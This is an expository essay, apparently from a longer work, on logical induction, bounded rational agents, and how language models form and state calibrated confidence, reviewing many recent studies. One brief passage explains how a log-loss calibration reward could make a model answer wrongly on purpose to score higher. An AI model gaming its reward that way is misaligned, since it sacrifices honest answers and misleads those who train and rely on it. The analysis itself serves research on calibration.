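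Suppose a share in each new claim that a digit is a 7 sells for 30 cents. A trader sells one share, waits until the stream of theorems settles that digit, and then sells a share in the latest claim. It loses 70 cents if the digit is a 7 and gains 30 cents otherwise. If a tenth of the digits are 7s, 100 sales earn a net 90 × $0.30 − 10 × $0.70 = $20.

Waiting limits the possible loss. A trader that sold a share every day would accumulate unsettled shares, and since each of these digits might still turn out to be a 7, its possible loss would have no limit. A trader that waits has only one unsettled share at a time, which can lose at most 70 cents. Its settled sales may lose money at first, and ten 7s in a row would lose $7. But if the proportion of 7s approaches a tenth, the total from these sales grows without limit in the long run, so its lowest point is finite. The trader therefore exploits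 the market.

If the price were 5 cents, a trader could buy instead and make an average of 5 cents per share. The same reasoning works for any fixed gap, however small, that keeps recurring. The price on day n must therefore approach 10 cents.

This result assumes that the digits are pseudorandom, meaning that no efficient rule can pick out an infinite group of them in which 7s are more or less common than one in ten. The rule may use past prices as well as arithmetic. If someone found a fast way to pick out digits of which 20% were 7s, traders would use it, and the price for those digits would approach 20 cents. The 10% therefore depends on which patterns an efficient method can find. Each digit either is or is not a 7, and its price goes to 0 or 1 once the stream of theorems settles it.

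### The guarantees and their conditions

The other guarantees follow from similar arguments about traders. They concern lists of claims that a polynomial-time program can write out, one claim for each day.

Suppose every claim on a list is a theorem, but the first takes one day to prove, the second ten days, the third a hundred, and so on. The price of the nth claim on day n still approaches 1. Otherwise, a trader could keep profiting by buying cheap shares and waiting for the proofs. *Logical Induction* compares this to the mathematician G. H. Hardy learning to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved formulas after verifying enough of the earlier ones.

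Prices also become consistent with logical relations between claims before anyone knows which claims are true. Suppose a slow program outputs 0, 1 or 2 for every input. As n grows, the day-n prices of the three possible outputs for input n approach a total of 1, even if running the program would take far longer than n days. This coherence covers only the relations that a fast program can list, and prices become fully coherent only in the limit.

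The calibration theorem assumes that the axioms can prove or refute every claim on the list. Suppose infinitely many of these claims had a price between 75% and 85% on their day. The running proportion of them that are true keeps returning to that range, or arbitrarily close to it. If the proportion converges, its limit is within the range.

The proportion of true claims may fail to settle because many logical claims can depend on the same fact. Suppose one claim depends on whether a remote digit of pi is even, the next ten all depend on a second digit, the next hundred on a third, and so on. A reasoner who can't predict these digits should give every claim 50%. But each new group makes up at least 90% of all the claims so far, so at the end of each group, either at least 90% or at most 10% of the claims so far have been true. This record makes the reasoner look badly calibrated even though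 its credences are right. A test of a language model could mislead in the same way if many of the questions depended on a single lemma.

Calibration is also easy to fake, so the unbiasedness theorems matter more. They apply to any infinite group of claims that an efficient rule can pick out, including a rule that uses the prices. In each group, the difference between the average price and the proportion of true claims repeatedly returns towards zero, and if it converges, it converges to zero. It is certain to converge if the rule picks claims rarely enough for a program to work out whether each one is true before the next comes up. This resembles multicalibration, with efficient rules in place of small circuits.

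Self-knowledge requires axioms that can describe computations, so that the reasoner can price claims about its own prices. Consider the claim that today's price of some other claim is between 60 and 70 cents. The price of the first claim approaches $1 if the second claim's price is inside that range by some margin, and zero if it is outside by some margin. The margin can shrink over time.

The margin matters for a claim such as "the price of this claim today is below 50 cents". If the price is below 50 cents, the claim is true and its shares are worth $1; otherwise they are worth nothing. The price approaches 50 cents, and traders can't exploit the remaining difference because their orders must change continuously with the price, which in effect means they see prices with limited precision.

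### Guarantees only in the limit

None of these theorems gives a useful bound on early errors. A logical inductor (a reasoner that meets the criterion) could set every price to zero on day 23 and still be a logical inductor, because a trader can make only a limited profit from one bad day. The same is true if the first million days are bad.

Mathematical logic explains why there can be no general bound. *At the Edge of Putnam's Program* (Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel, 2026) proves that no program can compute a probability function that gives every theorem of Peano arithmetic a probability of 1 and adds up correctly for claims that can be proved mutually exclusive in that arithmetic.

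The proof assumes that a program can compute these probabilities to any desired precision. The program could then go through the claims of arithmetic one by one, keeping either the claim or its denial, so that everything kept so far has a positive probability of being true together. At least one of the two choices always works, and the program would eventually find one that does by computing the probabilities precisely enough. It would therefore decide every claim of arithmetic without contradicting the axioms, which Gödel's first incompleteness theorem rules out.

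A program can compute prices that approach the final prices of a logical inductor for Peano arithmetic, but it can't compute the final prices themselves. No program can compute, in general, how many days a price takes to come within a given margin of its final value, because a program that could do this for every price and margin could also compute the final prices.

Mercier and colleagues show that some functions of this kind can be computed in the limit and that nothing better is possible. They find this unsatisfying because no one knows at any finite stage how close the current value is, or even whether it is too high or too low. Statisticians also rely on results about infinitely large samples, but they usually know how fast the error shrinks.

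The problem gets worse if the probabilities must also satisfy a condition that Gaifman proposed in 1964. It requires the probability that every number has some property to equal the limit, as n grows, of the probability that the first n numbers all have it. Mercier and colleagues prove that for arithmetic, this forces a probability of 1 on every truth, including those that have no proof, and 0 on every falsehood. No formula of arithmetic can even define these probabilities.

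Logical inductors don't meet this condition. If the axioms can't prove a claim, the probability they assign to it converges to a value below 1, even if the claim is true of every number.

The algorithm in *Logical Induction* is also impractical, as Garrabrant and colleagues acknowledge. They note that it uses its resources inefficiently, has no way to decide which claims are worth thinking about, and updates its beliefs in a way that is not very transparent. The algorithm shows that a single standard can cover calibration, approximate coherence and self-knowledge without requiring logical omniscience, but it does not show how to build a practical reasoner.

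### Making decisions

A logical inductor sets prices but takes no decisions. *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* extends the approach to an agent that faces a series of choices. Each time, the agent picks an option, estimates its reward, and then learns the reward of that option only. Its rivals are efficient programs, called hypotheses, which recommend an option and promise a certain reward. The agent has to meet two requirements:

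- In the long run, its estimates are not higher on average than the rewards it gets.
- If a hypothesis keeps promising more than the agent's own estimate, the agent must test it repeatedly by following its recommendation. The agent may go on rejecting the hypothesis only if the rewards in these tests fall short of the promises by a total that grows without limit.

Suppose that in each round the agent chooses between a sure reward x, which varies between 0 and 1, and the value of a remote binary digit of pi, which is 0 or 1. One hypothesis always recommends the sure reward and promises x. The sure reward always matches this promise, so the agent's estimate must eventually be at least x. Other hypotheses always recommend the digit and promise slightly less than 0.5. If the digits are unpredictable, the average reward in the tests is 0.5, which is more than these hypotheses promise, so the agent's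 estimate must also be at least 0.5 in the limit.

The agent now estimates at least the larger of x and 0.5. Because it can't keep overestimating, it must earn that much on average. It can only do this by choosing the digit when x is below 0.5 and the sure reward when x is above 0.5, with exceptions that become negligibly rare. The agent therefore learns to act as though the digit had a 50% chance of being 1, without being told to use probabilities.

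The theory also handles choices that refer to the agent itself. Suppose one option gives a reward of 0.5, and another gives 1 if the agent's program chooses the first option and 0 otherwise. A logically omniscient agent that knew it would choose the first option would prefer the second, which contradicts what it knew. The bounded agent avoids this contradiction. A hypothesis that recommends the first option and predicts a reward of 0.5 is right whenever the agent follows it, so the agent learns to expect at least 0.5. The second option gives 0 whenever the agent takes it, so the agent learns to take the first.

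These guarantees, too, hold only in the limit. The agent must eventually treat remote binary digits as 50–50 bets, but it may start with any other odds. The paper argues that no theory could give the best use of ten hours of computing on every problem, or the right odds for a bet with a colleague on a famous conjecture. Savage's question about how to allow for the time and effort that thinking takes therefore remains largely open. This theory describes how an agent can learn but puts no limit on how long that takes, and bounded optimality gives no method for finding the program it defines as best for a given machine.

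### What carries over to a finite model

No trained language model is known to meet the logical induction criterion, so the criterion applies to these models only by analogy. No finite test could settle whether a model meets it, because a model with any finite record of good or bad answers could still meet it later. A language model also stops learning when training ends, unless its developers train it further.

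Training with a proper loss still rewards a model for finding the same patterns that a trader would exploit. If the price of a 7 is 30% and should be 10%, a trader gains an average of 20 cents per share, and correcting the price would lower the Brier score by 0.2², or 0.04. But training is finite, so it mainly removes errors that are common in the training data and easy to detect.

The analogy also requires bettors with less computing power than the model. A trader with enough time to run the reasoner's own program could compute the exact price of the claim "the price of this claim today is below 50 cents", then buy a share if the price was below 50 cents and sell one otherwise. It would gain at least 50 cents either way. A reasoner that is safe from every polynomial-time trader must therefore use more than polynomial time itself. At most, one could ask that a language model's credences leave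 no profit for bettors that compute much less for each answer than the model does.

By that standard, a model that can't compute an answer should report the base rate for the narrowest class it can place the question in. Suppose someone picks a random whole number close to a trillion and asks whether it is prime. About one in 28 numbers of that size are prime, but a few quick checks change the odds.

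| What the model can establish | Correct credence that the number is prime |
|---|---|
| Only its approximate size | 3.6% |
| It ends in 1, 3, 7 or 9 | 9.0% |
| Also, it is not divisible by 3 | 13.6% |
| Also, it is not divisible by 7 or 11 | 17.4% |
| The result of a full test | 0% or 100% |

Every row is calibrated for numbers picked in this way. More computation improves resolution, and a model that must answer at once may have to stop at one of the middle rows. A logical inductor would not stop there, because primality tests run in polynomial time. But *Logical Induction* notes that its definition of efficiency is adjustable, and stricter time limits on the traders produce a faster but less capable reasoner. For a model that answers at once, the relevant limit is the computation that fits into a single answer.

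The base rate misleads if the class doesn't represent the questions people ask. Suppose a puzzle-setter multiplies pairs of primes with about six digits each. The products pass every check in the table, so the model assigns each a 17.4% probability of being prime, but none is prime. If the puzzle-setter used primes half the time and such products the other half, the right credence would be 50%. As with the ISBNs, the right probability depends on how the questions were chosen.

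Early cases can also be unlike later ones. The formula n² + n + 41 gives a prime number for every n from 0 to 39. Someone who knew only these 40 results and used them as the reference class in Laplace's formula would be 41/42, or about 98%, confident that the next result was prime. But one line of algebra shows that it is not, because for n = 40 the expression equals 40 × 41 + 41, which is 41².

A model may also never have learned a pattern that it could easily use. Suppose it checks the last digit but hasn't learned that a number is divisible by 3 if its digits add up to a multiple of 3. It gives every number near a trillion that ends in 1, 3, 7 or 9 a 9.0% chance of being prime. Over all these numbers, the model is calibrated. But a third of them are divisible by 3 and can't be prime, while 13.6% of the rest are prime.

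A bettor who knows the rule can sell shares in the first group at 9 cents and keep the full price. In the second group, the bettor can buy at 9 cents and gain about 4.5 cents per share on average. The average gain across both groups is 6 cents per number, and the bettor only has to add up each number's 12 or 13 digits. Limited computation would not excuse this error, because the model could run the same check with little computation if it had been trained to.

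## What a stated confidence reports, before and after reasoning

A model that can narrow a number's chance of being prime to 17.4% can still fail to write that figure in its answer, because estimating a probability and stating it are separate tasks.

### Three readings of one answer

Suppose a model works through an arithmetic problem, slips in the third line and finishes with "so the answer is 42". Its confidence in 42 can mean three things:

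- The token probability is the probability that the network gave to "42" as the next token. It might be 99%, because 42 does follow from the faulty line.
- The sampled confidence comes from repeating the problem. If 30 of 50 attempts end in 42 and no other answer is as common, it is 60%.
- The stated confidence is the figure the model writes when someone asks how sure it is. It might be 95%.

Only the stated confidence is meant as the probability that 42 is right. The token probability measures how well 42 fits the text before it, and the sampled confidence measures how reliably the model arrives at 42.

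Ma, Schell and colleagues (2026), in *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence*, tested token probabilities as a measure of confidence, using five open models and three sets of mathematics problems. Llama-3.1-8B solved 35% of the hardest set, but its final answers had token probabilities close to 100%. Its calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy, was 0.62. Averaging the probabilities of all tokens in the response, including the reasoning, lowered the error for every model on every set, because small dips in probability add up when the reasoning goes wrong.

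This average still had an error of 0.46 on the hardest set, compared with 0.05 on an easier set where the model solved 82%. The average probably stayed near 80% on both, so its good calibration on the easier set was partly luck. About 50 graded answers were enough to usefully remap the answer tokens' probabilities, but a remapping learned on the hardest set increased Llama's error on the easier set by 0.19.

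Repeating a question can show uncertainty that isn't apparent from a single answer. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* describes asking DeepSeek-V3 three times for the birthday of one of the paper's authors, each time requesting a date only if the model knew it. The model answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but the correct date is in autumn. Nakkiran and colleagues found that when base models answer directly, confidence measured by sampling repeated answers is usually calibrated. But sampling 50 answers takes about 50 times as much computation as producing one, and most commercial models don't provide their token probabilities, so users mostly rely on the confidence the model states.

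Researchers disagree about the best way to read a model's confidence. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) lists one study that favours stated confidence, one that favours token probabilities for less common questions, and one that favours agreement among samples. It finds that which one performs best can depend on the method of measurement, even for the same answers.

### From an answer to a number

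To state 70% confidence, a network has to estimate how likely its answer is to be right, carry that estimate to the place in the text where the number goes, and turn it into the token "70". A base model gets little practice at this from predicting text, because the percentages people write reflect their confidence in their own claims, not the model's confidence in its answers.

*How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues, 2026) examines whether a model computes its confidence when it reaches the request for a rating or earlier, as it finishes the answer. The experiments mainly used Google's open model Gemma 3 27B, which rated its answers to trivia questions. Each prompt contained a question, the model's answer, a line break and then the request. The network computes a set of internal values, called activations, at every token, and these can depend only on that token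 and the ones before it. The activations at the line break therefore can't depend on the request.

Kumaran and colleagues copied the activations at the line break from a case where the model was unsure of its answer into one where it was sure. The stated confidence fell, although the question and answer had not changed. The reverse swap raised it, and swaps at the next token had no such effect. In a version with a shorter prompt, they stopped the final token before the rating from drawing on the line break, and the rating changed in about 21% of cases. When they instead blocked that token's access to the question and answer, the rating changed in about 10% of cases, no more than in a control. The model seems to form a judgement as it finishes answering, store it at the line break and retrieve it when asked for a rating. They regard this as the main route to a stated confidence, but not the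 only one.

The stored judgement contains more than token probabilities. Six measures based on those probabilities together explained 10% of the variation in stated confidence, while the activations at the line break explained 38%. Kumaran and colleagues call this a richer evaluation of the answer, but Gemma's stated confidence was no better than average token probability at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones. In random pairs of one right and one wrong answer, stated confidence was higher for the right answer 71% of the time and average token probability 75% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

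*Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that small assistant models, with 3 to 9 billion parameters, state nearly maximal confidence more than 90% of the time, whether they are right or wrong. Their token probabilities separate right answers from wrong ones much better. The paper also cites Miao and Ungar's finding that a model's internal signals for calibration and stated confidence are orthogonal, so one can change without the other.

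In *Wired for Overconfidence*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) looked for the parts of the network that inflate stated confidence in two models with 3 billion parameters. They took wrong answers that a model had rated highly and replaced each with the true answer. Sometimes the rating fell sharply, meaning the model had given its wrong answer a much higher rating than the true one. By comparing the activations in these cases, they identified a set of connections that made up less than 0.6% of the network's total. Removing them eliminated about three-quarters of the preference for high confidence ratings over low ones.

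Adjusting ten components during the rating cut the calibration error on a set of factual questions from 0.49 to 0.11 in one model and from 0.57 to 0.02 in the other. The answers stayed the same, because the models had already given them. But some of the improvement came from lowering ratings indiscriminately. In the second model, the adjustment that cut the error to 0.02 had a worse Brier score (0.161) than a milder one that cut it to 0.06 (0.146). The stronger adjustment must therefore have left the ratings worse at separating right answers from wrong ones.

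Kale (2026), in *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models*, measured how much useful information models leave out of their stated confidence by training simple classifiers to predict from the activations of five open models whether an answer was right. On factual and logical questions, the best classifiers had a calibration error 0.17 to 0.20 lower than the models' stated confidence. Much of this improvement is unsurprising, because each classifier learned from graded answers and could correct any general overconfidence. But given a right answer and a wrong one, the classifiers also ranked the right one higher more often than the stated confidence did, by 9 to 15 percentage points. No rescaling of the stated numbers could achieve that improvement.

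### When a guess pays

A model may also answer confidently because its developers rewarded it for guessing. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* compares language models to students taking an exam that gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or a blank. A student who is only 5% sure of an answer will still score higher on average by guessing. The paper examined ten popular benchmarks in 2025 and found that nine graded answers only as right or wrong, with no credit for "I don't know".

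A penalty for errors changes this. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses L points and "I don't know" earns 0. A model with a probability p of being right expects p − (1 − p)L from answering, so it should answer only if

p > L/(1 + L)

The examiner therefore needs a penalty of t/(1 − t) to set the threshold at t. The table shows the expected score for a model that is 60% sure.

| Penalty for an error | Answer only if more than this sure | Expected score for answering at 60% |
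|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.60 |
| 1 | 50% | 0.20 |
| 3 | 75% | −0.60 |
| 9 | 90% | −3.00 |

(The 2025 paper misprints the penalty for a 75% threshold as 2, which would put the threshold at 67%.)

*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up in *Nature*, proposes that every question should state its scoring rule. The paper tried this with four leading models of late 2025 on SimpleQA's difficult factual questions. With penalties of 3 and 9 for a wrong answer, all four models scored below zero, so they would have done better by never answering. The questions stated the rule, so a test that rewards guessing can't explain these results. Either the models overestimated their chances of being right or they answered despite low confidence. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026)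 found that Gemma 27B, when given no confidence threshold, answered unless its confidence was below about 39%.

Kalai and colleagues also tested a simple remedy, in which the model answers twice and abstains if its answers disagree. Under ordinary grading, this reduced both errors and accuracy, so a developer seeking a high leaderboard rank would reject it. When the questions included the scoring rule, the remedy raised the score at every penalty for errors. At a penalty of zero, where abstaining makes no sense, the model picked the better of its two answers instead.

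Exam-style grading explains why models rarely say "I don't know", but it doesn't directly explain why they state 95% confidence. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) points out that a reward for correctness carries no information about how confident a model should be. If a developer grades only the answer, a model gets the same reward whether it states 95% or 20% confidence.

### Rewarding an accurate statement

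The obvious remedy is to grade the number too. Reinforcement learning makes a model produce many answers and then makes the well-rewarded ones more likely. Damani and colleagues added a Brier penalty to the usual reward in a method called RLCR. In the notation of *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), slightly adapted, let c be 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and let q be the stated confidence. Then

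reward = c − (q − c)²

A model with probability p of being right maximizes its expected reward by stating a confidence of q = p. This reward is then p − p(1 − p) = p², which rises with p, so choosing the answer most likely to be right also maximizes the expected reward.

Log loss is also a proper scoring rule, but it could reward deliberate errors. If a model was 50% sure of its answer, its expected score would be 0.5 for correctness minus 0.69 for log loss, or −0.19. An answer it knew to be wrong, given with a stated confidence of 0%, would score 0. The model would therefore score higher by answering wrongly on purpose whenever it was less than about 65% sure. The Brier penalty avoids this problem only if it has no more weight than correctness. At twice the weight, a model that was 25% sure would have an expected score of −0.125, so a deliberate error would again score higher.

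*Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) derives the same reward from the exam with thresholds. Suppose a right answer earns 1, a wrong one earns 0 and abstaining earns t, which creates the same incentives as the penalty above. If the model states 70%, the examiner counts its answer when t is below 70% and otherwise treats it as abstaining. Averaged over all values of t from 0 to 1, the score is 0.955 if the answer is right and 0.255 if it is wrong. Doubling these scores and subtracting 1 gives 0.91 and −0.49, the RLCR rewards for a stated 70%. A model with well-calibrated confidence can therefore use the same number to decide whether to answer at any threshold.

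*CALIBER* (Finlay, Kurien and colleagues, 2026) compared several rewards under the same conditions. The table gives its results on mathematics problems for a model with 7 billion parameters. In the paper's own method, also called CALIBER, the model states one confidence before reasoning and another after it, and the table uses the later one.

| Reward | Calibration error | Pairs with the right answer rated higher | Accuracy |
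|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting point) | 0.208 | 64% | 76.1% |
| Correctness only | 0.211 | 50% | 78.9% |
| Correctness and Brier (RLCR) | 0.092 | 75% | 78.6% |
| CALIBER | 0.028 | 81% | 78.0% |

Training for correctness alone made the model more accurate, but its stated confidence distinguished right answers from wrong ones no better than chance. The calibration rewards fixed most of this with almost no loss of accuracy. The reported errors for this problem set may be slightly too low, because Finlay and colleagues used the same problems to choose which version of each model to report.

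In *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly*, Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026) trained a model on factual questions with a reward algebraically identical to RLCR's. Calibration error fell from 0.383 to 0.049 and the Brier score from 0.504 to 0.166, while accuracy rose slightly, from 34.5% to 35.8%. Always stating the trained model's overall accuracy as the confidence would give a Brier score of 0.23, so the model had learned more than its average success rate.

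In a separate experiment, a model learned to write a marker during its reasoning whenever a step seemed unreliable. A classifier then used the model's activations to decide whether to look up outside information. The system did so for 88% of the questions that the trained model would have got wrong, compared with 15% for the untrained model. *RL-ARC* (2026) also uses confidence expressed during reasoning, and combines it with a Brier reward for the final stated confidence.

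A proper reward is not always enough to make stated confidence informative. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* reports that even after calibration training, stated numbers tend to cluster on a few values that right and wrong answers share. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) gives a reason for this: if a model writes 95% in practically every attempt, there are no attempts with 40% to reward, so training can't make that number more likely. The paper's solution is to fine-tune the model first on examples that cover the whole range of confidence values. The method in *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* instead reads the confidence from the network without sampling a written number, so that training can adjust it directly.

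### Forecasting one's own reasoning

Finlay and colleagues point out that a model's stated confidence estimates different things before and after reasoning. Before reasoning, it should be the model's chance of solving the problem across all the attempts it might make. Afterwards, it should be the chance that the particular answer is right, given how the model reached it.

Suppose a model solves 60% of a certain kind of puzzle. Half of its attempts produce an answer that fits every clue, and 90% of these are right. The other half leave something unexplained, and 30% of those are right. The best confidence to state is 60% before an attempt and either 90% or 30% after it, which still averages 60%. The Brier score falls from 0.24 to 0.15. An ideal forecaster can't do worse on average after reasoning, because it could repeat its earlier number if it learned nothing from the attempt.

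In practice, the later estimate relies on the same reasoning that produced the answer. A model that missed a false step while writing may well miss it again on review, just as 42 had a high token probability because it followed the faulty line.

Kale's *Beyond Calibration: Temporal LLM Confidence Assessment Across Languages and Local Settings* (October 2026) measured confidence before and after reasoning in GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which newer models have since replaced. Each model first estimated its chance of solving a question, having been told not to attempt it. It then answered with step-by-step reasoning. Finally, it saw the question and its own answer and estimated the probability that the answer was right. The study used 750 trivia questions, 500 mathematics questions and 400 logic puzzles.

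| Model and task | Calibration error before | Calibration error after | Right answer rated higher, before | Right answer rated higher, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, trivia | 0.195 | 0.194 | 57% | 61% |
| GPT-5.4, mathematics | 0.381 | 0.315 | 72% | 75% |
| GPT-5.4, logic | 0.483 | 0.286 | 68% | 69% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, trivia | 0.071 | 0.077 | 66% | 70% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, mathematics | 0.188 | 0.108 | 50% | 79% |
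| Claude Sonnet 4.6, logic | 0.341 | 0.472 | 77% | 70% |

Calibration on trivia hardly changed, as one would expect if answering takes little reasoning. In mathematics, Claude's early estimates predicted which problems it would solve no better than chance, but its later ones were fairly good. On logic puzzles, GPT-5.4's error fell by 0.20 while Claude's rose by 0.13. Kale attributes Claude's increase to false certainty from a long chain of reasoning. The mean error of the two models on logic fell slightly, which hides the difference between them.

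All four Brier scores on the logic puzzles, before and after, were between 0.31 and 0.47. Always saying 50% would have scored 0.25.

The logic results are harder to interpret because the study capped every output at 450 tokens, which may have cut off some long solutions before they reached an answer. Only the later estimate, made after the solution, could have taken this truncation into account. The cap might therefore explain part of GPT-5.4's improvement, though it is harder to see how it would make Claude's later estimates worse.

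Two annotators also sorted 200 wrong answers by type. Answers with invented facts had the highest average confidence, 84% before answering and 76% after, so writing out a false fact did little to help the model recognize it as false.

Attempting an answer did improve calibration on facts that the models were unlikely to know. Native speakers of Marathi, an Indian language, wrote 201 questions about local news. On these, GPT-5.4's calibration error fell from 0.42 before answering to 0.29 after, and Claude's fell from 0.38 to 0.26. Translating the standard questions into Marathi changed the errors by about 0.05 at most, so the language was not the main difficulty. The local questions also differed from the translated ones in other ways, including how people graded them, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of obscure facts.

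### Training an early estimate on a later one

A system could use a reliable early estimate of whether its answer will be right to decide whether to search the web, use a tool or call a stronger model before spending computation on an answer. In his distillation study, Kale tried to derive this early estimate from one made after the answer. He first trained a classifier to predict from the activations after each answer whether the answer was right. He then trained a second predictor to match the classifier's output using only the activations from before the answer.

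The second predictor achieved much of the improvement in calibration that comes from waiting for the answer. It needed few examples and also worked on other datasets of the same kind. The models' activations must therefore contain information about their likely success before they start to answer, even when their stated estimates are poor.

If the later estimate is calibrated, its average over many attempts equals the model's success rate, which is the right value for the early estimate. Training the early estimate to match the later one is then equivalent to training it on right and wrong outcomes, but with less noise, because an estimate of 80% carries more information than a single success. If the later estimate is biased, the early one will have the same bias. For example, an early predictor trained on Claude's stated confidence after the logic puzzles would also be overconfident. Kale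 avoids the most obvious version of this problem by using a classifier trained on graded answers as the teacher, rather than the model's own statements.

CALIBER trains the early confidence on outcomes instead. The model attempts each problem several times, and training rewards an early confidence close to the share of attempts that succeeded and a later confidence that matches the result of its own attempt. To test whether this pairing matters, Finlay and colleagues swapped the two targets. For a model with 30 billion parameters, the swap raised the later confidence's calibration error from 0.022 to 0.087 on mathematics, and from 0.025 to 0.143 on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions the model had not trained on. For the 7-billion-parameter model, the swapped version was slightly better on mathematics but worse on every new kind of question.

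Finlay and colleagues suggest that the early target teaches a model to recognize hard kinds of question, but they have not tested this directly. On new kinds of question, the smaller model revised its confidence modestly after reasoning, raising it by 5 percentage points on average when its answer was right and lowering it by 3.6 points when it was wrong.

### Whether models reason longer where it helps

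Deciding how long to reason also requires a forecast of how much further computation is likely to improve the answer. *Are More Tokens Rational* (Hu, Roshan and Varma, 2026) tests whether models use more tokens on problems that need more. Each problem lists several trials, and each trial gives the values (0 or 1) of up to 16 variables and an outcome. The model is given the rule, such as "the outcome is 1 if both variables are 1", and has to find the two variables it applies to.

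One strategy is to check each pair of variables against all the trials, and another is to go through the trials and eliminate whatever doesn't fit. Under the rule above (AND), a single trial with an outcome of 1 rules out every variable that was 0. Under XOR, where the outcome is 1 if exactly one of the two variables is 1, a trial usually rules out only pairs of variables, and 16 variables form 120 pairs. Elimination therefore requires keeping track of more possibilities with XOR.

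The models mostly checked pairs when there were few variables and shifted towards elimination as the number grew. The shift was weaker with XOR and barely present in the Qwen models. DeepSeek-R1's reasoning grew roughly in proportion to the number of variables and trials, and was longer for XOR. DeepSeek-R1 stayed almost perfectly accurate, while a related model without the same reasoning training got worse at XOR on larger problems. When the related model had to answer immediately, its accuracy quickly fell towards chance.

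Hu and colleagues conclude that resource rationality can emerge without any reward for saving computation. The extra tokens were clearly useful, but this conclusion is too strong. If time carries no penalty (c = 0 in Russell and Subramanian's q − ct), the best program is the most accurate one, and it will also write more about larger problems because there is more to check. Even a mechanical routine that tests every pair would produce longer text as the problem grows.

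To show a trade-off between accuracy and computation, an experiment would have to change the price of tokens or the stakes, as the bus experiment did with people. Hu and colleagues changed neither. They also acknowledge that longer reasoning may reflect a model's difficulty keeping track of intermediate results rather than a deliberate allocation of effort. The switch in strategy is more interesting, because it seems to depend on how much work elimination saves. But other evidence suggests that models don't judge well when to stop. In Filbry and colleagues' games, for example, models used thousands of tokens to recheck correct answers.

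### Limits and rewards

Models state very high confidence mainly because of their training, which is also the main cause of their overreaction to evidence. Training the same network with a different reward largely removes the overconfidence. In Guo and colleagues' experiment, 89% of the model's wrong answers came with a confidence above 70% before calibration training, and 4% did afterward. The training left most of the network's internal representations intact and mainly changed the tokens that express confidence.

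A shortage of computation explains why early estimates separate solvable problems from unsolvable ones so poorly, since the model hasn't yet done the work that would distinguish them, but it doesn't explain why those estimates are miscalibrated. The model in the puzzle example had no information about any particular attempt and could still correctly report 60%. Likewise, a model's inability to detect its own faulty step excuses its failure to lower its confidence, but not its becoming less calibrated than before it started, because repeating the early estimate would have taken less computation and been better calibrated.

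Calibration training also leaves some errors that more memory or computation wouldn't necessarily fix. Finlay and colleagues trained their models on mathematics and then tested them on SimpleQA, where they answered only about 5% of the questions correctly. The 30-billion-parameter model trained for correctness alone had a calibration error of 0.94, meaning it reported almost full confidence in nearly every answer. CALIBER reduced the error to 0.40. A model that always reported 5% confidence would have been almost perfectly calibrated, but it would have needed feedback on similar questions to learn that figure.

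## Whether a limited, incoherent system has beliefs

Training can make a model's stated confidence match its record, but a sceptic could say that the number still doesn't report a belief, because the model has none. One argument for this has three steps:

1. Beliefs must be coherent.
2. A system with limited memory and computation can't be coherent.
3. Such a system therefore has no beliefs, only outputs.

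Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) note in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* that the philosophers Donald Davidson and David Lewis both treated coherence as a precondition for having any beliefs. If a man says that a bridge is safe and advises his family to drive over it, but refuses to cross it himself, nobody could say what he believes about the bridge.

But the argument uses "coherent" in two senses. Limited systems can't be fully coherent, because that would require certainty in every logical truth. Davidson required only that beliefs largely fit together, and a limited system's beliefs can. The conclusion follows only if belief requires full coherence, in which case people have no beliefs either.

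### Minimal rationality

Cherniak (1981), in *Minimal Rationality*, asks how rational a creature must be to have beliefs. His test is whether attributing beliefs to it helps predict what it will do. In one story, for example, Sherlock Holmes wants to find a hidden photograph, so he has Watson throw a smoke bomb and shout "fire". As Holmes expected, his opponent runs to rescue the photograph because she wants to keep it and believes that fire would destroy it.

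Two simple theories of belief can't account for this success. In an assent theory, a person believes whatever she would affirm. She might affirm that it is raining and that the dam will break if it rains, but never conclude that the dam will break, and so stay in the valley below it. Her beliefs would then predict what she says but not what she does. A theory that treats a language model's stated confidence as its belief, regardless of what else the model does, is also an assent theory.

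The opposite theory requires a believer to take every action that makes sense given her beliefs and desires. Under this theory, anyone who is ever forgetful has no beliefs, so Holmes couldn't have attributed beliefs to his opponent. More resources wouldn't help because, as Cherniak points out, even a creature that could compute with the whole galaxy until the end of the universe would have finite memory and time.

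He proposes a standard in between, under which a believer must make some, but not necessarily all, of the sound inferences that seem useful to her. Someone who only ever inferred "p and p" from "p" would fail. A believer must also avoid enough of the actions that make no sense given her beliefs, so someone who acted at random would fail too.

"Some" is vague, and almost anything might meet a standard this loose. Cherniak (1983), in *Rationality and the Structure of Human Memory*, makes the standard more informative by predicting which inferences people will miss. A person can think about only a handful of items at once, and the rest stay in long-term memory, organized by topic. Cherniak imagines a man called Smith who knows that flames ignite gasoline and that his match has a flame, yet holds the match near a gasoline tank to see whether the tank is empty. Smith was looking for light, so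 he recalled what he knew about lighting but not what he knew about starting fires.

Real scientists make the same kind of mistake. Long before the discovery of penicillin, microbiologists knew that moulds cause clear spots in bacterial cultures and that a clear spot means no bacteria are growing there. They seem to have associated the first fact with laboratory contamination and the second with theory, so they didn't consider that moulds might release something that stops bacteria from growing.

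Language models easily meet the basic standard. They draw many useful inferences, and in Filbry and colleagues' tests the stronger models were rarely open to a Dutch book within a single chat. The models' lapses are harder to predict than Smith's. For example, a note that the user had drunk coffee made one model's stock forecasts less coherent, and nobody could have predicted this from what is known about how the model organizes its memory.

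### One mind, several sets of credences

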